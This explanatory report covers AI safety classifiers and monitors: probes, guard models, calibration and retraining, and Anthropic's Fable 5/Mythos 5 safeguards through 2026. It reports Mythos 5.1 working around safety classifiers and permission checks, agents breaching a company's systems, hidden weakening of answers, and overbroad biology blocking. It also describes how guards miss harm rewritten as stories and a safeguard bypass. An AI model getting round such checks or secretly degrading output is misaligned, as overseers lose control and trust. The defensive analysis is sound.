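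The recipe may also need to change if the new model accepts longer inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested an attention probe, which learns how heavily to weight each token. After training on short prompts, it missed 88% of the attacks in very long ones, where a harmful request might take up a tiny part of nearly a million tokens. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the miss rate to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

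The team then designed a probe that scores every stretch of ten tokens separately and keeps the highest result. Trained on short prompts alone, it missed only 3% of the long attacks. The best design may vary by setting, though. When the team tried its designs on a different model, Google's open Gemma 2, with a dozen unrelated classification tasks, the ordinary attention probe was among the best.

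### Other costs of using probes

A probe can slow down the guarded model even though it does little arithmetic. Alfano and colleagues measured this on a system that held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, and the probe sharing the four graphics chips that ran Beam, the system produced 4.8% less text. The typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth chip reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but output per chip fell by about 20%.

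Accuracy depends on what the operator wants to catch. In long records of agents at work, Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the rules in a prompt. Alfano and colleagues trained the probe for this task but not Kimi K3, so the comparison doesn't show that probes are better than text classifiers in general. At the same settings, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. On single requests, the text-based models also did better when the operator could tolerate only a few false positives.

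Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over a model's activations than over its answers. But when Gemini rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe that Kramár and colleagues at Google chose for further tests missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model that checked the text, missed 21%. Google's probe used one layer and checked only the user's request, whereas Anthropic's used every layer and also checked the answer, so the two may not be equally easy to fool.

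Google also combined the methods in a cascade, which used the probe's result when the score was very high or very low and sent the remaining cases, fewer than 10% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower average error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

### The price of staying outside

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of avoiding the probe. The text-only cascade needs eight times as much computation as the combined system, so if the combined system adds about 1% to the cost of running Opus 4, the cascade adds about 8%. For the additional seven percentage points, the operator avoids having to retrain a probe each time the model is replaced.

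For a large AI developer, retraining the probe is almost certainly cheaper. Opus releases are ten weeks apart on average, and seven percent of the cost of running a popular model for that long would be far more than a few thousand dollars of training or even the cost of a large testing program. The opposite might be true for a company with little traffic, because its running costs are low but testing a new probe costs the same regardless of traffic.

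A developer could also use both, by keeping a text-only cascade ready and switching to it on the day it replaces the model, while it trains and tests the new probe. Users would have protection from the start, and the developer would pay the higher running cost only until the new probe was ready.

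## Whether a classifier stays accurate on a new model's text

A company that uses a ready-made text filter usually can't pay testers to attack it each time it is paired with a new model, as Anthropic does, so it has to rely on published error rates measured on text from other models. Several research teams have measured how much those rates change when the same filter is used on text from a different source.

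### Open guard models

Most ready-made filters are guard models, language models that a developer has fine-tuned to label messages as safe or unsafe. Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023, and Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard followed. The versions compared in *GLiGuard* (2026) have 12 billion weights (Llama Guard 4), 27 billion (ShieldGemma) and 8 billion (Qwen3Guard), though smaller versions exist. These guards mostly apply categories of harm that their developers chose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reasons about whether a message violates a policy that the operator writes. ShieldGemma also accepts a written policy, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested both guards with written policies. Anyone can download these guards.

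### The same guards on ten models' answers

The most direct test keeps the guard fixed and varies the model that wrote the answers. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards this way. It grouped answers to jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a public safety test, by which of ten chat models wrote them. The table shows each guard's lowest and highest F1 score, with the chat model in brackets.

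| Guard | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.0 (OpenChat) | 88.9 (Qwen) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) |
| HarmBench-Llama | 70.6 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) |
| Llama Guard | 44.4 (Llama 2) | 74.6 (Koala) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 (Llama 2) | 91.2 (Starling) |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 (Llama 2) | 92.6 (Zephyr) |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 33.3 (Llama 2) | 83.3 (Starling) |
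| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) |

Some of this spread may come from differences in how many of the answers are harmful, which change F1 even when a guard's error rates stay the same. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 50 of 100 answers are harmful, its F1 is 90. If only 10 are harmful, it catches 9 and wrongly flags 9, and its F1 falls to 64. Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse many requests, so probably few of its answers were harmful. That would explain why eight of the nine guards scored lowest on Llama 2, including two that Meta had trained on answers from its own Llama models.

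The share of harmful answers can't explain all the differences in score, though. Llama Guard 2 scored 88.9 on Qwen's answers and 78.4 on Zephyr's, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive scored 66.7 on Qwen's and 89.3 on Zephyr's. Both guards classified the same answers, so if their error rates had stayed the same, both would have scored higher on whichever set had more harmful answers. At least one guard's error rates therefore changed with the model, unless the opposite results are due to chance, which is possible if the sets were small.

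Liu and colleagues suspect that training on a single model's answers causes the variation. The Aegis guards were trained on Mistral's answers and varied the most. WildGuard and the two HarmBench guards were trained on answers from a wider range of models and varied less. Llama Guard 2 is an exception, since it was trained only on Llama answers but varied less than either HarmBench guard.

All ten chat models date from 2023, and they may not have received the same mix of prompts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested eight mostly newer models on the same 6,795 harmful questions, each with five Wikipedia passages attached. It measured consistency rather than accuracy by counting how often a guard's verdict on an answer changed when the guard also received the passages. Across five guards, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The team checked 150 of these changes by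 hand and found that 64% had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

The rate again depended on which model had written the answer, and no model had the lowest rate with every guard. Answers from Google's Gemma 7B led to the fewest changed verdicts with Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the most with gpt-oss-20b, a general-purpose OpenAI model used as a guard. So even if one guard handles a new model's answers well, an operator can't assume that another guard will.

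### How harmful text differs between models

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 recent models, mostly by asking agents to prepare test cases for safety classifiers. In its harassment examples, DeepSeek wrote step-by-step guides, Kimi invented realistic personal details and Grok used hostile symbols. More capable models tended to produce more varied harmful text (correlation 0.55). Their text also tended to be more severe, but that correlation was weaker (0.35) and could easily be due to chance. Greater variety is a problem for a fixed filter because more of the harmful text is likely to differ from the filter's training examples.

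A change in style alone can affect a classifier's accuracy. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful answers missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench guard, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful answers but wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%. Rewriting the answers as bullet points had little effect on the results.

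With only 50 harmful answers, each one counts for two percentage points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. The larger ones suggest that a new model that tends to write in story form could get much more harmful text past some of these guards. Guards differ in how sensitive they are to presentation. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changes of tone and framing affected Llama Guard 4's verdicts but hardly affected those of gpt-oss-safeguard.

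### Prompts from outside public benchmarks

Published scores may overstate a classifier's accuracy even before the model changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it classified 91.0% of the 1,300 prompts from public collections correctly and only 33.8% of the 145 written for the study.

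Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. The public set included about 500 harmless prompts, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, so a guard that rarely blocks anything would score lower on the new set for that reason alone. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The mix of prompts does not explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from about 90% on the public set to about a third on the new one.

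The guards with the smallest drops were Llama Guard 3 1B and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Both blocked more than a third of the harmless prompts, so choosing a guard by the size of its drop could be a serious mistake.

Young suggests that some guards may have been overfitted to the public prompts or trained on them. The new prompts were also harder by design, because many phrase a harmful request in professional language. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. People might disagree about whether a filter should block this, although Young reports close agreement between annotators on the new set.

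This test varied the prompts, not the guarded model, so it is only indirect evidence about model replacement. It suggests that a guard's score on a public benchmark poorly predicts its performance on unfamiliar text.

### From chat answers to agent records

Replacing the model can also change the form of the text, for example when a company turns a chatbot into an agent. Pham and colleagues tested guards on agent records, and larger chat guards did no better than the smallest Qwen3Guard, which scored 9.8. A Qwen3Guard with 4 billion weights scored 8.3, and Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, scored 7.3.

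AgentDoG, a guard with 4 billion weights trained on agent records, scored 71.1 on the same test. PolicyGuard, trained to detect violations of written policies, scored 87.6 on a test of that kind but 7.1 on the agent records. The general-purpose models GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.5 and 61.9. A specialized guard can therefore be the best choice for one form of text and nearly useless for another. A large general model is more consistent but costs more to run.

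Qwen's tests of its streaming filter indicated that chat guards also have trouble with written reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) compared guards on text from reasoning models, from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, and found that within a family, guards built on larger models detected unsafe content better. Young found the opposite on prompts, where Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion weights classified 59.9% correctly and the version with 8 billion only 48.4%. An operator therefore can't rely on size when choosing a guard for a new form of text.

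### Calibration and thresholds

A guard can also rank a new model's answers correctly and still block the wrong number of them. Most guards answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The guard computes a number for each word, u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and the operator can turn these into a score:

score = e^u / (e^u + e^s).

A guard is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the answers with a score of 0.8, for instance, 80% should be harmful. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a guard is 95% confident in 800 verdicts and gets 90% of them right, and is 70% confident in another 200 and gets half of them right. Its calibration error is

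(0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 20) = 8 percentage points.

The nine guards that Liu and colleagues tested had average calibration errors between 11.4 and 28.0 points on four collections of answers, and they tended to be overconfident. The error also changed with the model that wrote the answers. WildGuard had similar F1 scores on answers from Llama 2 (80.0) and Koala (81.6), but its calibration error was 17.0 points for Llama 2 and 37.3 for Koala.

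Suppose a guard scores the old model's harmless answers at 0.4 or less and its harmful answers at 0.6 or more, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. The new model writes more calmly, which lowers u − s by 2 for every answer. A harmless answer that would have scored 0.4 now scores 0.08, and a harmful one that would have scored 0.6 now scores 0.17. The order is unchanged, and a threshold of 0.12 would still separate the two groups. But at the old threshold of 0.5, the guard misses every harmful answer that would previously have scored below 0.88.

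A guard's threshold can be wrong for a new model even if the guard responds to each kind of text as before, because models differ in how often they give harmful answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports 159 prompts to which exactly one of the tested models gave a harmful answer. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful answers and no model from another family did.

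The effect follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (new model's odds of harm ÷ old model's odds of harm).

Suppose 10% of the old model's answers to risky prompts were harmful, and half of the answers that scored 0.5 were harmful. The new model gives harmful answers only 1% of the time. The odds that an answer scoring 0.5 is harmful are now 1 × (1/99) ÷ (1/9) = 1/11, so only one in twelve such answers is harmful. To block only answers that are more likely harmful than not, an operator would have to raise the threshold to about 0.92. The operator could keep the old threshold if the goal is only to limit the false positive rate, because the scores of harmless answers haven't changed.

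### Resetting the threshold

Choosing a new threshold is the easiest fix, and it can work well if the guard still scores harmful answers above harmless ones. An operator can run the guard on ordinary traffic from the new model and pick a threshold that blocks, say, 0.5% of it, which limits false positives. This needs few labels because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless.

Measuring the miss rate is harder because it takes labeled harmful answers from the new model. If a guard misses 10 out of 100 harmful answers, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 17%. The labels are uncertain too. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people labeled the same set of answers, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103.

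Temperature scaling, a related method, corrects overconfidence by dividing u and s by a number T before computing the score. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, but the order of the answers stays the same. Liu and colleagues chose T for each guard on one collection of prompts and applied it to others. For answers, this reduced the average calibration error of eight of the nine guards by at most 3.3 points and increased the ninth's. Neither method helps when harmful and harmless answers get the same scores, as may happen when a guard misses harmful stories.

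Before collecting labels, an operator can check what has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of requests and running it through the system before and after every update. The measure is

D = share of requests with a different outcome,

where an outcome might be an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If 60 of 2,000 outcomes change, D is 3% and staff have 60 cases to inspect. The method misses a request that both models answer if only the new answer is harmful, so *RADE* also recommends scoring the answers themselves and testing on fresh requests.

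A company that rents a model may not know when the model's behavior has changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares a guard's latest 100 or 200 scores with earlier ones. It detected 86.8% of the changes, taking about 40 messages on average with the 100-score window. But most of these changes were from harmless to harmful prompts, a much bigger shift than most model replacements would cause. On mixed traffic like that of real products, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the alarm.

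### Retraining the guard

If the guard no longer ranks answers correctly, the operator can retrain it on the new kind of text. When Pham and colleagues retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard on safety cases in several formats, its calibration error on agent records fell from 49.2 to 7.9 points. The training penalized the guard when it was more confident about one version of a case than its results on the other versions justified. Without that penalty, the error was 26.4 points, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 22.4.

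Better calibration also reduces the work for human reviewers. When the guard referred uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model, the version with the penalty handled 73% of the agent records itself, compared with 34% for the version without it.

Retraining can also make a guard much worse. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained three guards to detect attacks that unfold over a long conversation. One version of each guard was trained on full conversations, and others were trained on only the user's messages, formatted as a list. Qwen3Guard caught 54.9% of attacks after training on full conversations, 93.8% with bulleted lists and 33.6% with numbered lists. Llama Guard caught 75.1% after training on full conversations and 24.1% with bulleted lists. A retraining method that works for one guard may therefore fail for another. These percentages count only attacks, so a guard that flagged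 everything would score 100%, and an operator also has to test the retrained guard on harmless conversations.

Classifiers that take a model's embeddings (its numerical representations of text) as input depend on that model, much as probes do. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that such classifiers failed when the embeddings shifted by as little as 1% to 2%, and recommends retraining them at every model update.

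An intermediate option is to leave the guard alone and correct its verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a wrapper that estimates whether each verdict is correct. When traffic changes, the operator first updates those estimates and retrains the guard only if that fails. The wrapper caught as much as 81% of the unsafe content that a guard had missed. In a trial with ten kinds of harm that were absent from the wrapper's training, most problems didn't require retraining the guard. The trial varied the kind of harm but not the guarded model, so it's unclear how well this approach would work after the model is replaced.

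### Changing the written policy

With a guard that takes a written policy, an operator can change the rules in minutes. If a new model can operate a web browser, for example, the operator can add a rule about entering passwords on unfamiliar sites. Changing the policy helps when its definition of harm is out of date, but it may not help the guard recognize harm that the policy already covers. ShieldGemma takes a written policy, but it missed more harmful answers when Eiras and colleagues rewrote them as stories.

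Guards also differ in how well they apply an unfamiliar policy. Pham and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a guard trained to follow user-written policies. It scored 75.5 on its developers' own test, compared with 13.2 for Llama Guard 3. On another policy test, the two scored about the same, with 59.3 for DynaGuard and 59.5 for Llama Guard 3.

A guard that reasons before answering can also run out of tokens before it gives a verdict. When She and colleagues set gpt-oss-20b to reason at length, this happened in about 20% of cases. Leong found that with a limit of 16 tokens, the reasoning models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. Some software turns an empty reply into a default score, which may let the message through. An operator who switches to a reasoning guard should raise the token limit and treat an empty reply as a failed check.

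## One model with two sets of safeguards: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Most tests of guard models use text that researchers collected in advance. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products with different safeguards. Over the next five months, it changed those safeguards several times and the model twice. The case gives unusually direct evidence of which repairs need a new model.

### Two products from the same weights

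Anthropic announced an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend important software. On June 9, it released the model's successor in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for the Glasswing partners. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair.

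Without safeguards, this model is far more dangerous than Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic had previously offered to everyone. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The test left out some of the browser's normal defenses, so real attacks would succeed less often.

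Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's programming interface blocks the request and gives developers a reason, unless they have turned on the fallback. Users lose less from a fallback than from a refusal, but the fallback is safe only if Opus 4.8 either cannot give dangerous help or has adequate safeguards of its own.

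For cybersecurity, Fable 5 has a probe and a text classifier, arranged much like the combined system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. That safeguard, unlike the probe, would work the same way with any model.

### Tests before the release

Anthropic built an automated attacker from Opus 4.7 that tried to get several models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever a classifier stopped it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Its success rate was lowest with Fable 5, the most capable of the three models, almost certainly because Fable 5 had much stronger classifiers. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' view that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers, although many of the tasks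 were simple.

In a longer exploit-writing test, with no attempt to evade the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so an agent could do some of the work before being blocked.

Human experts made more progress. Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and none worked. Resistance to published jailbreaks is therefore a poor predictor of how well a layer will resist new ones.

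Anthropic also tested nearly the same safeguards around two models in a pair of jailbreak contests. In the public contest, people attacked Opus 4.8, guarded by the same text classifier as Fable 5 and by a probe trained on the same data but for Opus 4.8. In the private contest, people attacked Fable 5. The public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, and two succeeded, each on a single task. The private one drew 2,000 attempts and no successes. At the public contest's rate, 2,000 attempts would produce 0.04 successes on average, so the private result can't show whether the safeguards worked equally well around both models. The public contest does confirm that Anthropic can move the text classifier to another model unchanged.

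### Harms outside the classifiers' subjects

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, comparing them isolates the effect of the safety layer. Anthropic gave both models harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy, including violent extremism and surveillance. Mythos 5 responded safely 97.09% of the time, and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, did so 96.94% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the classifiers made no measurable difference. They target a few subjects, and safety on the rest depends on the model's training.

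The system prompt mattered more for some of these harms. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time without a system prompt and 96% of the time with Anthropic's system prompt for the Claude.ai app. That 38-point gap is much larger than the margins of error (14 and 6 points). For harms like these, a company that moves to a new model can't count on Fable-style classifiers to make up for weaker safety training.

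### Harmless requests and hidden limits

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions, counting both harmful and harmless requests. But the rate varied widely between users. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to fall back for most questions about biology and chemistry, which made it nearly useless to professional biologists. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

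Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, described the safeguards as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The company later estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Users objected more strongly to a limit they couldn't see. The original system card, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), said that when users asked for help building the most advanced AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling them. The card listed three methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

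Hidden limits are harder for a rule-breaker to notice and work around, but they also leave an honest researcher unable to tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt. Fortune (2026) reported that critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. Policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted in the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, called the practice "shockingly hostile".

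On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic responded to the backlash by saying that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The company apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

The new version is also easier to move to another model. Steering vectors and adjusted weights work with only one model, whereas a fallback needs a way to detect the request and an older model to answer it. Anthropic made the change in one day, far too short a time to retrain a model of this size, which suggests that it had to change little of the product.

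### The suspension and the repair

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

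Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier trained to target the behavior in the report. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. On June 26, the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline.

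Anthropic changed the safety layer, almost certainly without changing the model's weights. It described a new classifier but no retraining, and the model came back under the same name. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure.

How much we can learn from this about repairing a layer depends on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic's explanation is that it sets the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", so a minor jailbreak gives an attacker access only to requests within that margin.

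Anthropic has an interest in calling the bypass minor, but others can check its claim because several of the comparison models are public. If the claim is right, the repair prevented little harm. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities unless its own safeguards stop it. The episode is therefore good evidence that Anthropic can close a known gap without retraining the model, but it gives little reason to think Anthropic could contain a serious gap in time.

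Anthropic's standard is that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it will update them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. A repair that took 19 days, as long as the June outage, would leave the classifiers vulnerable between the jailbreak and the update. Negotiations with the government probably took up part of the outage, so training the classifier may have taken much less time.

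The export controls also covered Mythos 5, although the Amazon report was about Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could repair the safeguard layer without changing the model, but the fault in that layer still led the government to suspend customers' access to the model in both forms.

### What carried over to the next models

Anthropic's next large change was to the biology classifier, whose rules it rewrote over several weeks to allow more harmless uses before retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Most questions about lab results or symptoms now get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the 85% figure doesn't measure how many it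 misses.

By then, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. This change replaced the fallback model, not the guarded model. A more capable fallback model gives better answers to harmless questions that the classifier flags by mistake, but it can also give more help to an attacker whose request the classifier flags correctly. Anthropic considers Opus 5 much less capable in biology than Fable 5, but it will have to make that judgment again each time it changes the fallback model.

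Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, were the first test of the safety layer with new weights. The two models again shared one set of weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models, Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic updated the cybersecurity safeguards and, because the new model was better at hacking, widened their safety margin.

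It also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This can be consistent with a wider margin because Anthropic counts as false positives only the uses that it did not intend to block, so harmless requests inside the deliberate margin may not count. The comparison is also with the June launch rather than with July, when the new classifier was flagging more harmless code.

At the same time, Anthropic relaxed one rule by letting all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, much as Opus 5 does. Less than three months earlier, the government had suspended Fable 5 after a report that researchers could get it to find vulnerabilities. Some of what an operator asks a classifier to block is a policy choice, which can change faster than the model or the classifier's accuracy.

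The model's own refusals did not improve with its abilities. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A company that relied only on safety training would have lost some protection by upgrading.

The table shows what changed at each step.

| Date in 2026 | Model weights | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | New (Fable 5) | New classifiers, with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
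| June 10 | No reported change | Visible fallback replaces hidden limits |
| July 1 | No reported change | New cybersecurity classifier |
| August 7 | No reported change | Retrained biology classifier, with fallback to Opus 5 |
| September 1 | New (Fable 5.1) | Same biology safeguards, updated cybersecurity safeguards |
| November 9 | New (Fable 5.2) | Cybersecurity and biology safeguards remain |

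Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs for the life sciences and cybersecurity. The division into two products has lasted through two changes of model, although Anthropic has rebuilt parts of the safety layer in that time.

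### The pause in general releases

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would not release new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improve. This pause is separate from the delay in training the next model, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the same day.

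The pause came even though Anthropic had repaired its safeguards three times over the summer without replacing the model. Fixing each problem as it appears after release is not enough, because the harm from each miss grows with the model's abilities. A layer can therefore become inadequate even if it works as well as before.

The Firefox results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts to write an exploit, and a layer lets through 1% of them. Those 100 attempts produce about 9 working exploits if the model succeeds 8.8% of the time, as Opus 4.8 did, and about 88 if it succeeds 88.4% of the time, as Mythos 5 did. To keep the number at 9 with the stronger model, the layer would have to let through only 0.1% of attempts.

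Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects the same reasoning. It has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools (including weaker AI models), how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Because of the first criterion, the same gap in a classifier could be rated minor for one model and severe for a more capable one.

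Anthropic's decisions in 2026 follow this pattern. It had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough for Fable 5, so it blocked questions about most of biology. For Fable 5.1, it widened the cybersecurity margin. An operator can compensate for a more dangerous model by widening the margin for a while, but each increase blocks more harmless requests unless the classifier also becomes more accurate. At some point the product loses too much of its value, and the operator has to improve the classifier or hold back the model.

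A more capable model may also bypass the safety layer itself. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

The pause may have other reasons. Better filters could mean fewer false positives as well as fewer misses, and Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for slower progress in general, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Still, the pause applies to new models, while Fable 5.2 remains available to everyone. Anthropic apparently considers its present filters good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for a more capable successor.

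## Monitors that watch agents they were not trained on

Anthropic monitored how its own staff used Mythos 5.1 and found that the model sometimes worked around safeguards. Reading usage records by hand is slow, so Google DeepMind (2026) uses other AI systems as "supervisors" for its agents. A company that replaces the model inside an agent would like to keep its monitor, even though the monitor was trained on the behavior of older models.

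### What a monitor reads

A monitor judges the record of an agent's work, whereas a text filter judges one answer at a time. This record often runs to 100,000 tokens or more (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, *Divergent Paths*, 2026). It contains the user's messages, the agent's actions and the results of its tool calls, and may include the agent's written reasoning. Some harm is visible only across several steps. For example, reading a password file and uploading a file can each be part of a normal task, but uploading the password file to an unknown address is probably a leak.

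*Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) describes monitors that receive only an agent's visible messages and tool results, not its reasoning, because future models may not write their reasoning down. The monitors were trained on 8,688 agent records, half of them harmless. Each monitor writes a short explanation, then scores from 0 to 10 how strongly the record suggests scheming, meaning that the agent is secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

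However, an agent's reasoning can provide an earlier warning. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that a monitor of the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Measuring how well a monitor ranks runs

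Researchers often measure monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one failed and one successful run. The failed run has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

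AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't show whether the old threshold still suits a new model. It also gives weight to false positive rates that no operator would accept, so *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* uses only the part of the curve with false positive rates up to 20%. Even a 1% rate can produce many false alarms. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's monitoring system has analyzed about a million coding tasks, for which a 1% rate would mean roughly 10,000 false alarms.

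### Monitoring agents that might not mean well

Most of the events that Google DeepMind's monitors flag come from agents that misunderstood a request or were overeager. AI control is an approach in which developers prepare for a worse case, designing safeguards to hold even if the guarded model is not well-intentioned. Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's plan for this in *GDM AI Control Roadmap*. They do not think current models are strategic or seriously misaligned, but they assume the worst when planning.

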